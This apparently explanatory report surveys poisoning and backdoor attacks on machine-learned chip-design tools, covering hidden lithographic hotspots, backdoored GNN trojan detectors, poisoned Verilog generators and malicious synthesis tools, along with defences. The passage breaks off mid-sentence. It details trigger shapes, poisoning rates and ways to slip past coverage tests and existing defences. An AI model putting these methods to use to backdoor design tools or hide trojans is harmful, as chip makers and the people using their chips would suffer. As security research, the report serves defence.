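# Poisoning and backdoor attacks on AI-driven chip design and electronic design automation tools

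## How chips are designed and where learned software enters

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips, check them and prepare them for manufacture. Over the past decade, researchers and EDA companies have added machine-learned models to this software. Some generate hardware code, some predict how a layout will turn out when manufactured, and some search circuits for malicious additions.

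A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples or the finished model can change the behaviour. Data poisoning means corrupting some of the examples a model learns from. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen. In chip design, either one can put faulty or malicious logic into a chip or cause a checking tool to miss it.

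Chip companies usually cannot fix a flaw discovered after fabrication, as the survey *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, 2024) points out. The stakes therefore differ from those in ordinary programming, where a company can send out a corrected version.

### From a written specification to a layout

*CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019), a study of how design software could sabotage the chips it helps to make, uses a very small circuit as an example. The circuit reads a stream of bits and outputs a signal when the pattern 0, 0, 1 appears. Its design starts as a written specification, which may be no longer than that sentence.

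An engineer then writes register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the language Verilog, to describe what the circuit does in each clock cycle. For the detector, the code defines three states that record how much of the pattern has arrived, and rules for moving between them. Larger designs sometimes start one level higher, as a program in a language such as C. A high-level synthesis tool converts that program into RTL code, assigning each operation to a clock cycle and to the hardware that performs it.

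Next, a logic synthesis tool turns the RTL code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. It picks the gates from a library file that records each gate's delay, power and other properties. One library that Basu and colleagues used holds 177 gates. The detector needs two flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) to hold its state and a few gates to compute the next state. Two flip-flops can represent four states, but the detector uses only three, so one is unused.

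A placement and routing tool gives every gate a position on the chip and draws the wires. A timing analyser finds the slowest path through the circuit, which limits the clock speed. Sign-off, the last round of checks, compares the layout with the netlist and the factory's geometric rules, and checks for electrical problems such as interference between neighbouring wires. The design team then releases the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, after which errors are very expensive to correct.

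Engineers also check the design between these steps, in three main ways:

- Simulation feeds inputs to the design and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It can only ever try some of the inputs.
- Formal verification proves that a stated property holds, or produces a counterexample. It does not depend on chosen inputs, but its memory needs explode on large designs, so engineers often limit it to a fixed number of clock cycles.
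- Equivalence checking establishes that two descriptions of a circuit behave alike. Engineers routinely run it between the RTL code and the netlist.

Equivalence checking only helps if one of the two descriptions is trustworthy. Engineers call the trusted description the golden reference. A later section covers designs that don't have one.

### Where the learned models sit

Code generation happens early in the design flow. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists the training data for some early code generators. VeriGen started as a general code model, and its developers trained it further on about 400 megabytes of Verilog from GitHub and textbooks. RTLCoder used 27,000 pairs of instructions and code. Nvidia trained ChipNeMo on its own internal database. Anyone can publish Verilog on GitHub, whereas corrupting Nvidia's internal data would take an insider or a break-in. The survey also covers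 models that repair bugs and models that write assertions, the formal statements a design must satisfy. A corrupted assertion-writing model could weaken the checks without changing the design.

At the layout stage, some models predict where wires will become too crowded, and others predict whether a small patch of the layout will print with defects. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaChip, Google's system for placing the blocks of a chip, has contributed to chips that went to industrial tape-out.

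Older Trojan detectors apply fixed rules, such as looking for logic that hardly ever affects the output. Basu and colleagues note that one of these, FANCI, flags between 1 and 8 per cent of all the nodes in a circuit, even when the circuit is clean. On a large industrial chip, that may be too many for anybody to inspect, which is a practical reason to use learned detectors instead. These are trained on labelled examples of clean and infected circuits, so their accuracy depends on the labels being correct. Many are graph neural networks (GNNs), which learn from items and the connections between them, so they can process a circuit as a graph.

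Design agents work across all the stages. Zang and colleagues describe an agent as a language model that breaks a task into steps, writes the RTL code or the scripts that drive the EDA tools, runs the tools, reads their logs and tries again. They grade automation from level 0, manual layout, to level 4, where a human states only the intent. A model makes suggestions at level 2 and acts while people monitor it at level 3.

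Zang and colleagues also address the worry that a probabilistic model has no place in engineering that tolerates no errors. They reply that the model only makes proposals. Conventional tools (the compiler, the timing analyser, the rule checker) check each one, and the agent must try again if a check fails. This is a fair answer for honest mistakes but a much weaker one for sabotage, because a malicious circuit can compile, meet its timing and obey every geometric rule.

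### Adoption by late 2026

All three large EDA suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, offered design agents by the end of September 2026, though the agents still depended on the older tools, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

On 10 February 2026, Cadence launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent, a tool for creating and verifying designs from specifications and high-level descriptions (Cadence, 2026). In *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification*, Benson (2026) reports more than 1,000 tape-outs credited to the company's earlier AI-enabled tools.

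Synopsys's agents were newer and mostly on trial. On 11 March, Synopsys (2026) presented a set of agents that write RTL code from natural language, check its style, build tests and run verification repeatedly until the design meets its targets. On 26 July, Synopsys (2026) added an agent that runs the whole verification cycle. The company says it produces validated RTL code up to 50 times faster than verification without its agents. Customers were still evaluating these products. A day later, Synopsys (2026) named one user, the processor maker AMD, which was evaluating autonomous workflows for its next products. Downing (2026) reported in September, in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, that general availability was due by the end of the year.

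Jalapeño, OpenAI's processor for running language models, is the clearest case of a finished chip designed with help from AI. On 24 June OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that the company's own models had sped up parts of the work. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) added that AI had helped to optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits and had shortened the cycles of design and verification. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months, starting from the team's first hiring in mid-2024. Neither figure shows how much time the models saved.

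Many engineers at OpenAI and its partner Broadcom also worked on Jalapeño. Zang and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no agent based on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without a human in the loop, and OpenAI's account of Jalapeño doesn't contradict that. Learned models already help design commercial chips, including their arithmetic circuits, but the most autonomous products were only reaching customers during 2026.

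### Trojans, triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that usually stays dormant until a rare condition, called the circuit trigger, occurs. The trigger can be a particular combination of signals at one moment, such as a 1 at the output of a gate that almost never produces one. It can also be a sequence spread over many clock cycles, which a simple counter can track. Because the trigger is rare, testing is unlikely to activate the trojan and reveal it. The payload is the harmful result, such as a wrong output, a shutdown or a leaked encryption key.

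A backdoored model has a trigger too, and the two are easy to mix up. The model trigger is the word, shape or sub-circuit in a model's input that activates the backdoor. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a code generator so that it reacts to the word "robustly". An engineer asks for a detector of the pattern 0, 0, 1 that works "robustly". The generator returns a detector that works, plus a counter that silences its output after 65,536 uses. The word is the model trigger. It acts once, at the engineer's desk, and its payload is the tainted code. The full counter is the circuit trigger, and it acts inside the finished chip, perhaps months after someone has bought it. (The RTL-Breaker experiment, the subject of a later section, attacked code generators through chosen words in this way.)

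The backdoor and the trojan need different defences. Deleting the trigger word from a request stops the backdoor from activating but does not fix code the generator has already written. Finding the counter protects only that chip, because the model is still backdoored. A backdoored generator also doesn't have to insert a trojan. It might instead write an adder that is slower than it should be, with no trigger in the circuit.

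Poisoning is a common way to create a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted. In clean-label poisoning, every corrupted example keeps its correct label, so a reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

Two measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) describes the attack:

ASR = inputs with the model trigger that give the attacker's result ÷ all tested inputs with the model trigger

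If 45 of 50 requests containing "robustly" produce the counter, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90 per cent. For a trojan detector, the ASR is the share of infected circuits carrying the model trigger that the detector labels as clean.

Pass@1 describes how good a code generator is at its ordinary job:

pass@1 = benchmark tasks for which the first answer passes all tests ÷ all tasks

An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged pass@1 on ordinary requests, since users would drop a generator that had visibly got worse. Pass@1 has limits even without an attacker. Zang and colleagues cite a pass rate of about 63 per cent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the common benchmark VerilogEval, and compare relying on such small tasks to judging an aircraft engineer by paper planes. Pass@1 can also miss a backdoor. The detector with the counter passes any test that runs it fewer than 65,536 times, so it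 scores the same as a detector without the backdoor.

### Who could corrupt a design tool

The experiments assume different attackers, and a result that holds for one may mean little for another.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor of data | A small share of the public code or circuits used in training | The training procedure and the rest of the data |
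| Insider designer | In-house designs, their labels and some requests to the model | The design software itself |
| Supplier of a trained model | All the training data, the training procedure and the model's parameters | The buyer's later checks |
| Supplier of reference or tool files | Gate libraries, scripts, rule files and documents that tools and agents read | The model's parameters |
| Maker of the design software | The program, its updates and any model inside it | Checking tools from other companies |

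An outside contributor needs no position of trust but has the least power, so the poisoning rate matters most in experiments that assume this kind of attacker. A supplier of trained models can poison as much of the data as it likes, so in that case a low rate matters less than whether the buyer would notice the poisoning.

Basu and colleagues give two reasons a maker of design software might tamper with its tools. Several EDA companies also sell ready-made circuit blocks, which compete with their customers' designs, so they would benefit from a tool that made a rival's block slightly worse. A government could also force a domestic EDA company to ship altered tools to customers in another country.

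### Compromised tools before machine learning

The risk of attacks on chip design predates the use of learned models. *Trojans in Early Design Steps* (Polian, Becker and Regazzoni) described design tools and bought-in circuit blocks as realistic points of attack, and even the specification as a possible target. *Analysis of Attack Surfaces and Practical Attack Examples* (Sunkavilli, Zhang and Yu) later examined open-source tools for field-programmable gate arrays, chips that the user configures after manufacture.

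The most worked-out demonstration is by Pilato, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis*. Their attacker is a rogue developer of a high-level synthesis tool, who could slip changes into an update for selected customers. They modified Bambu, an open-source tool of this kind, so that it could add three trojans to the circuits it generated:

- The degradation trojan adds idle steps to the computation. The answers stay correct but arrive later, by up to 17 per cent in the worst-hit test circuit.
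- The battery trojan makes idle arithmetic units do calculations whose results go nowhere. With at most four units altered, power consumption rose by more than 20 per cent in one test circuit, and the added area stayed below 3 per cent.
- The downgrade trojan cuts the number of rounds in a cryptographic circuit, for example from 10 to 7 in the cipher AES-128, which makes it easier to recover the key. This one needs an accomplice who marks the right variable in the design.

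The first two wait for a counter to reach 65,536 executions, and the third waits for a chosen sequence of inputs. The trigger circuitry took up less than 4 per cent of the area in the worst case. Ordinary simulation showed nothing wrong, because the slower and more power-hungry circuits never give a wrong answer and random inputs never hit the sequence for the third. Equivalence checking after logic synthesis would not catch the tampering either, because it uses the already tainted RTL code as its reference.

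A malicious logic synthesis tool could add a forbidden transition between two states of the small pattern detector, or make use of the spare fourth state. Pilato and colleagues planted both changes in a netlist, and a commercial equivalence checker caught both. Basu and colleagues accordingly rate the impact of malicious logic synthesis as low and that of malicious high-level synthesis as high. The trojans are of much the same kind, but only with logic synthesis is there a trusted, precise description from before the tampering to check the result against.

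A language model that turns English into RTL code has the same role in the design flow as a high-level synthesis tool, but it is somewhat harder to defend because engineers cannot run an English description to find out what the circuit should output, as they can with the C program given to a synthesis tool.

*CAD-Base* extends the argument to the rest of the flow, including the tools that do the checking. A formal verification tool could examine fewer clock cycles than the engineer asked for. In one test, the tool found a trojan that leaks an encryption circuit's key when it checked all four requested cycles, but missed it when it checked only three. The only outward sign was that the run took 19 seconds instead of the expected 27. A placement and routing tool could write out two netlists, a clean one for the timing and formal checks and an infected one for the factory, because the design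 flow that Basu and colleagues describe never compares them. A timing analyser using a falsified gate library could let defective chips pass the factory's tests.

They also describe a malicious tool that could inspect each design it processes and act only when it recognises something worth attacking, such as the rounds of an encryption algorithm. This is a forerunner of the trigger in a backdoored model. In a conventional program, a reviewer with access to the source could in principle find the code for this behaviour, but a backdoored model stores the behaviour in its parameters, so there is no corresponding code to review.

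These experiments show what a compromised tool could do, but they give less evidence of how an attacker would compromise one. Pilato and colleagues rebuilt Bambu itself. Basu and colleagues had no source code for some of the commercial tools, so they simulated a compromise from outside with a script or a swapped library file. Their targets were public test circuits and one commercial processor design, the ARM Cortex-M0.

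### The record of real incidents

None of the sources consulted here reports a poisoned AI design tool that affected a real chip, though such a case may exist. The best-known public allegation of a planted hardware backdoor, in an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story, concerned tiny chips added to server circuit boards, not design software. The companies named in the story denied it.

A real case might also be hard to recognise. Pilato and colleagues observe that premature failures are difficult to trace because they appear long after a component has gone into production. A chip that slows down after a fixed number of uses would look to its owner much like one that is wearing out.

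## Poisoned layouts that hide manufacturing defects

Some learned models predict whether a small patch of a chip layout will print with defects. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied such a model in *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, which they describe as the first analysis of data poisoning in chip design software. (CAD, computer-aided design, here means the same as EDA.) Their attacker is one dishonest employee who does not tamper with the model and labels every training example correctly.

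### Lithographic hotspots

A factory prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a mask of the layout's shapes onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon wafer. The shapes are so small that diffraction blurs them, and each one affects how its neighbours print. Design rules, such as a minimum gap between two pieces of metal, prevent many defects. But some patterns obey every rule and still print badly when conditions in the factory vary slightly. Two wires may merge into a short circuit, or one wire may break. Engineers call such a place a lithographic hotspot. If they find it early enough, they can change the layout or adjust the mask.

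The most reliable way to find hotspots before manufacture is to simulate the printing. Engineers cut the layout into small square clips, and the simulator computes how the metal in each clip will print and marks predicted defects. *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulation took an average of 3,779 milliseconds per clip, compared with 1.34 to 4.69 milliseconds for four neural networks. At these speeds, simulating the 238,408 test clips from the first poisoning experiment one after another would take more than ten days, while a network would need between 5 and 19 minutes.

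An older shortcut is to compare the layout with a library of known hotspots, which is also fast but often misses patterns outside the library. A trained network can recognise kinds of hotspots that were absent from its training data.

The networks need many labelled clips. *Enhancing Layout Hotspot Detection Efficiency with YOLOv8 and PCA-Guided Augmentation* (2024) points out that chip factories have plenty, because they process many layouts and know where the hotspots are. A design company can also make its own training set by simulating the layouts its engineers draw, and the attack exploits this practice.

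### How one small shape hides a hotspot

Liu and colleagues imagine a design company that is replacing simulation with a network. It pools the layouts of all its designers as training data, and one of those designers wants to sabotage its products. The creator or host of a public dataset could also do the poisoning, they note, but their experiment follows the insider. The attack has three steps:

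1. The insider adds a small piece of metal to some sound layouts and contributes them to the pool. The simulator labels them as free of hotspots, which is true.
2. An honest colleague trains the network on the pooled data. Because the added shape keeps appearing in sound layouts, the network learns it as a sign of soundness, alongside the genuine signs.
3. Later, the insider adds the same shape to a layout that contains a real hotspot. The network gives the shape more weight than the hotspot and passes the layout.

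The added shape is the model trigger. (An adversarial attack, by contrast, leaves the training alone and alters the input to an honestly trained network.) To escape notice, the shape must meet four constraints:

- It must not touch the existing metal, since that could change what the circuit does.
- A sound layout must remain sound after the insider adds the shape.
- The shape must be at least 65 nanometres from any other metal, to satisfy the spacing rule.
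- It must copy a shape that already occurs in the dataset, so that it looks ordinary.

The researchers picked small shapes, such as a cross or a square. They tried different positions on a sample of clips and chose the one where the most clips still obeyed the design rules. They then simulated the results and kept only the clips whose labels had not changed.

Their clips came from an open-source design, laid out with a freely available design kit for a 45-nanometre process. They could not use the usual industrial datasets because those lack the settings needed for simulation. Each clip was 1,110 nanometres square and counted as a hotspot if at least 30 per cent of a predicted defect lay inside a 195-nanometre square at its centre.

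The clean training set had 72,363 non-hotspot clips and 104,855 hotspots. Liu and colleagues added 7,586 poisoned clips, which made up 4.1 per cent of the combined set. They then trained a fairly small, nine-layer convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. When trained only on clean data, the network found 95 per cent of the hotspots and correctly passed 82 per cent of the non-hotspot clips. After poisoning, it was no less accurate on ordinary clips, but it passed 97 per cent of the hotspots that contained the trigger shape, which is the attack success rate (ASR).

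Even the clean network misses one hotspot in twenty, so an engineer who found a missed hotspot would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

The ASR does not account for how often the shape fails to fit. The researchers tried to add it to every clip, but only 13,888 of the 145,489 test hotspots could take it within the constraints. They used a single position, so the insider could have hidden roughly one hotspot in ten there. An insider free to choose the position might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

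### More networks and less poison

*Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a longer study by the same team, added a second shape and a deeper network with 13 layers. The deeper network was 6 percentage points more accurate on sound layout clips, but it was also easier to backdoor. It passed every test hotspot that contained the shape used to poison it, for both shapes. When the team trained it on both shapes together, either one could hide a hotspot, with an ASR of up to 99 per cent. They repeated the attack on three other types of network proposed for hotspot detection (residual, sparse and binarised), and it succeeded nearly every time.

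Liu and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned clips. When these equalled 0.05 per cent of the clean clips, or fewer than 100, they had almost no effect. The network's outputs began to shift at 0.1 per cent for one shape and 0.3 per cent for the other. At 3 per cent, or about 5,300 clips, the attack success rate was close to 100 per cent. They trained only one network at each level and caution that the results show a trend, not exact thresholds.

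In the experiment, the researchers took the poisoned clips from the whole dataset, and only about a tenth of the defect-free clips had room for the shape. A real insider could use only their own layouts. One designer in a team of thirty might supply about 3 per cent of the data, but to poison 3 per cent of it, they would have to be responsible for a large part of the dataset or deliberately draw layouts that leave room for the shape.

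### Why checking the labels finds nothing

Many poisoning attacks rely on false labels. In a well-known example from image recognition, the attacker puts sticky notes on stop signs and labels the pictures as speed-limit signs. Anyone who looks through the training data can spot the false labels.

The hotspot attack uses clean-label poisoning, so none of the training clips is mislabeled. Simulating them again would produce the same labels, because the original labels came from simulation. Each clip is also a legal layout made of familiar shapes. The poisoning misleads the network because, across thousands of clips, the trigger shape appears with a defect-free label far more often than it would in unpoisoned data.

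Liu and colleagues checked whether the poisoned clips stood out in some other way. When they plotted the training clips by similarity, the poisoned clips were mixed in with the rest. In a plot of the trained network's internal responses, however, the clips containing the shape formed separate groups, and hotspots with the shape lay closer to the non-hotspot clips than to the other hotspots. The researchers left open whether a defender could use this separation.

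### Letting several networks vote

The longer study also tested a defence in which the company divides the clips according to who supplied them and trains a separate network on each part. The networks then vote on every new clip, and a dishonest designer corrupts only one of them.

Liu and colleagues tested this with three design teams, one of which supplied poisoned clips. The table compares the attack success rate against a single network with the rate against the three voting networks. The two sets of figures come from separate experiments that split the data differently.

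| Network | Shape | ASR, single network | ASR, three networks voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers | First | 97% | 13% |
| 9 layers | Second | 96% | 15% |
| 13 layers | First | 100% | 7% |
| 13 layers | Second | 100% | 10% |

The remaining attacks succeed about as often as one would expect. The corrupted network nearly always votes that a hotspot with the shape is sound, so the hotspot gets through if either of the other two networks misses it. If each of those misses 5 per cent of hotspots independently, about 10 per cent will get through.

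Voting adds almost no training computation, because the total amount of training data stays the same. But the company has to know who supplied each clip, and the researchers could not say whether companies keep such records. The defence also fails if dishonest designers corrupt two of the three networks. The researchers tested it against only one dishonest insider, and they left open how to divide the data in a company with hundreds of designers.

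### The Bias Busters defence

Computer scientists had already developed defences against backdoors in image recognition. Three of them were candidates for hotspot detectors:

- Neural Cleanse works backwards from the finished network to reconstruct possible triggers, then trains the network to ignore them.
- Fine-pruning removes some of the network's artificial neurons and retrains what is left.
- NNoculation first retrains the network on randomly altered inputs, then uses a second network to reconstruct the trigger.

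Liu, Tan and colleagues (2021) examined these defences in *Bias Busters* and concluded that they do not suit this setting. Some defences need a set of examples guaranteed to be free of the trigger. The company has no such set, because any of its designers might be the dishonest one, and simulation can show that a clip is sound but not whether it contains the trigger. Other defences add random noise to the training data. That works for photographs, but each point of a layout either has metal or does not, and randomly scattered specks of metal would break the design rules.

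In *The Dark Side*, a survey of security problems in machine learning for EDA, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) note that most predictive models in this field choose between two classes or estimate a number. Many defences designed for classifiers with a large number of classes therefore do not apply.

Bias Busters instead changes the training data before the network learns from it:

1. The defender takes every training clip. There is no need to know which clips are poisoned or what the trigger looks like.
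2. The defender makes new versions of each clip by changing its metal shapes slightly.
3. A simulator labels each new version as sound or as a hotspot, whatever the label of the original was.
4. The defender adds the new versions to the training data and trains the network as usual.

The third step breaks the backdoor. When a training set is enlarged with altered copies, the copies normally keep their labels, so a blurred picture of a cat is still labelled as a cat. But a change of a few nanometres can turn a sound layout into a hotspot, so some altered copies of the poisoned clips become hotspots while still containing the insider's shape. The training set then has the shape in both hotspots and sound layouts, and the network can no longer use it to tell them apart.

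Liu and colleagues tested the defence on two network designs and report that it can cut the attack success rate from 84 per cent to about 0. The backdoor was weaker to begin with than in the longer attack study, where the rate reached 100 per cent.

The main drawback of this defence is the time simulation takes. In their longer attack study, Liu and colleagues needed 893.58 milliseconds on a single processor thread to make one poisoned clip and check it by simulation. If a new version for the defence takes about as long, making one for each of the study's 177,218 clean training clips would take about 44 hours. Making several versions of each clip would multiply that time, although a company could spread the work over many processors. The company would need these simulations only when training the network, and could still use the fast network for everyday checks.

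Bias Busters works only if small changes turn enough of the poisoned clips into hotspots. An attacker who knew about the defence might evade it by putting the shape only in very robust layouts, which stay sound when an edge is moved slightly.

### How much harm the attack could do

A hidden hotspot is a much cruder form of sabotage than a hardware trojan because it cannot leak a key or wait for a secret signal. In the first study, the insider only keeps colleagues from finding hotspots that arise by accident. The insider in the longer study may also design faulty layouts if the network passes them.

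According to Liu and colleagues, the company wastes design effort if someone finds the hotspot before fabrication, and loses yield if nobody does, meaning that fewer of the manufactured chips work. A short circuit or a broken wire will often show up when the factory tests the chips, so the company would mainly lose money and time.

Which of the two happens depends largely on whether the company still simulates the layout before tape-out. Sun and colleagues describe simulation as the reference method in mainstream EDA tools and see the networks as most useful earlier, when designers check and correct a layout many times and need quick answers. A company that works this way would catch the hidden hotspots in the final simulation, though possibly after doing a lot of work based on the faulty layout. The attack is much more dangerous to a company that has stopped running the final simulation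 because its network seems accurate enough.

It is also unclear how often anyone would be able to carry out the attack. Xie and colleagues judge that a company that trains models for its own use is "much less vulnerable to malicious attacks" than one that gets them from a supplier. That seems right for attackers outside the company, who cannot easily reach its data, but less so for a dishonest employee, whose layouts routinely go into the training set.

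Xie and colleagues expect more models to come from outside suppliers. They also describe proposals to train a shared model on several companies' private data, and warn that doing so could bring many additional risks. If the companies kept their layouts secret from one another, none could inspect the others' clips, and an insider at one company might be able to backdoor a detector that all of them used.

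The experimental evidence is narrow. All four papers (the two attack studies, Bias Busters, and the work by Sun and colleagues) use the same collection of layouts and have Kang Liu as an author. The 45-nanometre process is also several generations old. The mechanism is simple enough that it probably works elsewhere, but the exact success rates may not hold for modern commercial chip layouts.

### Newer hotspot detectors

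Sun and colleagues used standard methods to highlight the parts of a layout clip that most influenced the results of three earlier hotspot detection networks. The highlighted areas were often corners or long metal edges unrelated to the defect. One of the three networks, a 2019 design, closely resembles those in the poisoning experiments. If such a network relies on irrelevant features even when its training data is unpoisoned, it is less surprising that it so readily learns to rely on an added shape.

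Their own detector first learns to draw the area where the simulator would mark a defect, then uses the drawing to classify the clip as a hotspot or sound. It found all but 2 of the 888 hotspots in the test set (99.78 per cent) and raised false alarms on 5.29 per cent of the sound clips. In one of its mistakes, the detector classified a hotspot as sound even though the area it had highlighted lay on the defect. An engineer who noticed the contradiction could send the clip to the simulator.

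The same kind of contradiction might expose a backdoor, but Sun and colleagues report no test with poisoned data. The design may not prevent the attack, because in training a layout clip without defects comes with an empty drawing. A network trained on poisoned clips could therefore learn to draw nothing whenever the insider's shape is present.

Other researchers have made detectors more resistant to altered inputs. *Robustify ML-based lithography hotspot detectors* reports a training method that lowered the average success rate of attacks that use such inputs by 53.9 per cent. The method protects a network trained on clean data, so it does not remedy poisoning.

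Detectors are also taking on broader tasks. The 2024 work uses YOLOv8, a network for locating objects in images, to try to find several hotspots at once in layouts of different sizes. *LDU-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models that accept images understand lithography defects. The poisoning experiments used one shape at a fixed position in a small clip, and the network only had to classify the clip as containing a hotspot or not. It is not yet known whether a single shape could hide all the hotspots in a large layout, or only those close to it.

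## Trojan detectors trained to overlook marked circuits

The insider in the hotspot experiments hid flaws in the way a layout prints. Other researchers have tried a similar attack on models that search for hardware trojans. The attacker trains a detector to label any circuit containing a certain logic pattern as clean, then adds that pattern to trojan-infected circuits.

The added pattern is the model trigger. It matters only while the detector examines the design and, unlike the trojan's own circuit trigger, has no effect in the finished chip.

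### How a graph neural network examines a circuit

Companies often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. They usually have no golden reference for a bought block. Yasaei, Yu and Al Faruque, in *GNN4TJ*, proposed a detector that does without one. It is a GNN that takes in RTL code and labels the whole design as clean or infected. A longer paper by Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, sets out the steps:

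1. The software combines the design's files into one and parses the code.
2. For each signal, it traces the other signals, constants and operations that determine its value. It then merges these traces into one data-flow graph and trims any disconnected parts. In the graph of an adder, for example, links lead from the output through XOR operations to the inputs.
3. It gives each node in the graph a list of numbers that records the node's type, such as an XOR operation, a constant or a clock signal.
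4. The network updates each node's numbers by mixing in those of its neighbours. It does this twice, so each node ends up with information about nodes up to two links away.
5. It scores the nodes and discards the lowest-scoring 20 per cent.
6. For each of 200 features, it keeps the highest value found in any remaining node. A final layer converts these 200 values into a probability that the design is clean and a probability that it is infected.

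Each update in step 4 follows this formula:

new X = σ(N × X × W)

X has one row of numbers for each node. N records which nodes are linked, adjusted for how many links each one has. W contains the weights the network learns in training, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

A trojan changes the graph. For example, in *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) added to a processor a trojan that counts certain instructions and, once the count passes 100, replaces the incoming instruction with one that disrupts the processor. This adds a counter, a comparison and a branch to the graph. Because step 6 keeps only the highest value of each feature, a distinctive pattern in one part of a circuit can determine the label of the whole design. That helps the detector notice a small trojan in a large circuit, but it also lets an attacker's pattern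 influence the result.

Yasaei and colleagues tested the detector on 132 designs, 85 of them infected. To simulate an unfamiliar block, they set aside all versions of one circuit for testing and trained on the rest, then repeated this for the other circuits. The detector found 97 per cent of the infected designs, and 92 per cent of the designs it flagged were infected. It took about 21 milliseconds per design. *HW2VEC* (2021), an open-source tool that includes a new version of the detector, came close to these results.

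### A pattern that changes the graph but not the circuit

Researchers had already backdoored GNNs that process other kinds of graph. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) describes one attack that uses a random subgraph as the trigger and another that trains a generator to design a trigger for each graph. Adding random links does no harm in a social network graph, but in a circuit it could connect two gate outputs to the same wire or change what the circuit computes. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) shows that a randomly generated pattern corrupts even a tiny benchmark circuit.

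They therefore built their model trigger from working logic. It had to leave the circuit's function unchanged and pass coverage tests. Engineers use these tests to check whether a simulation runs every statement and switches every bit between 0 and 1, and logic that stays idle looks suspicious. Adding a constant and then subtracting it preserves the result, but in their example only one bit in eight ever switched.

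A chain of inversions meets both requirements. XORing a bit with 1 flips it, and an even number of flips restores it. In one example, an 8-bit adder passes its result through 12 inversions in a row. The sum is unchanged and every bit in the chain switches, but the data-flow graph gains a long tail.

The attacker puts the chain directly in front of one of the circuit's outputs, where it is part of the main graph, so the trimming in step 2 does not remove it. The attacker can easily adjust the pattern's size. For example, writing the inversion of each bit on a separate line produces a bigger graph for the same logic.

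### Who trains the detector

The attacker in PoisonedGNN is an outside company that trains models as a service. A chip design company sends it the training circuits and a description of the network, and gets back the trained parameters. The attacker adds the chain to some infected circuits and relabels them as clean. It also adds the chain to some circuits that are already correctly labeled as clean, so the network learns to associate the chain with the clean label.

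Unlike the hotspot attack, this one uses false labels, but the design company never sees them because training happens elsewhere. An accomplice then sells the company a circuit block that contains both a trojan and the chain.

Before accepting the detector, the company measures its accuracy on test circuits. None of them contains the chain, so the test does not activate the backdoor, and a well-made backdoored detector should score as well as an honest one. (SafeTune, a defence covered in a later section, uses a GNN to filter poisoned training data and could have the same weakness if an untrusted company trained its network.)

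### Results on eighteen test circuits

Alrahis and colleagues attacked the trojan detector GNN4TJ using circuits released with its code. The trojans come from Trust-Hub, a public collection of infected circuits. They tested three targets, an encryption core (AES), a serial communication circuit (RS232) and a small microcontroller (PIC). For each target, they tested the detector on versions of that circuit and trained it on other circuits. Each dataset has only 29 circuits, and the test sets contain 5 circuits for AES, 5 for PIC and 8 for RS232.

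They varied the pattern size from 20 to 50 per cent of the nodes in the circuit's graph, and the poisoning rate from 15 to 25 per cent. With so few circuits, a 15 per cent rate meant poisoning four. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100 per cent with patterns of 30 per cent or more, and averaged 83 per cent with 20 per cent patterns. The published averages imply an ASR of only about 60 per cent with 20 per cent patterns and a 15 per cent poisoning rate.

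Poisoning made the detectors less accurate on ordinary circuits, so a company that knew what accuracy to expect might have rejected many of them when it tested them. Before the attack, the detectors were right on 80 per cent of the AES and PIC test circuits and 87.5 per cent of the RS232 ones. Afterwards, their accuracy on ordinary circuits averaged 57 per cent with the smallest pattern and 78 per cent with the largest. Large patterns are easier for the network to distinguish from ordinary logic, so they do less damage to its other decisions. But they are also easier for a person reading the code to notice, since a pattern half the size of the AES graph has about 7,000 nodes.

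Even the accuracy of the detectors without a backdoor is hard to interpret. In a later test of a defence, Alrahis and colleagues' detectors labelled every circuit as clean and scored 20 per cent on AES and PIC and 12.5 per cent on RS232. Each test set must therefore contain exactly one clean circuit. A detector that labelled every circuit as infected would score 80 per cent on AES and PIC and 87.5 per cent on RS232, the same as the detectors without a backdoor. An accuracy test on these circuits could not distinguish a working detector from one that labels everything as infected, let alone reveal a backdoor.

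The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from the same few circuits. It also appears to include the one that was clean to begin with, which a detector should label "clean" anyway. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of little more than half. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed on other designs.

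### Multiplexers instead of inversion chains

In *GRAFT*, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2026) object that long chains of inversions do not occur naturally in real designs, so an analysis tool might flag them. They study the circuits to choose both the shape and the position of the pattern.

The shape is a graphlet, a small connected pattern within a larger graph. Software counts how often each graphlet of three to five nodes occurs in the available circuits. The attacker prefers one that never occurs, because the network has learned nothing about it. The attacker also favours candidates with few links, which are easier to fit into a circuit, and those that are more common in circuits with the label the attacker wants.

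The attacker chooses the position in two steps. The first ranks the nodes by degree centrality, the share of all other nodes to which a node is directly linked:

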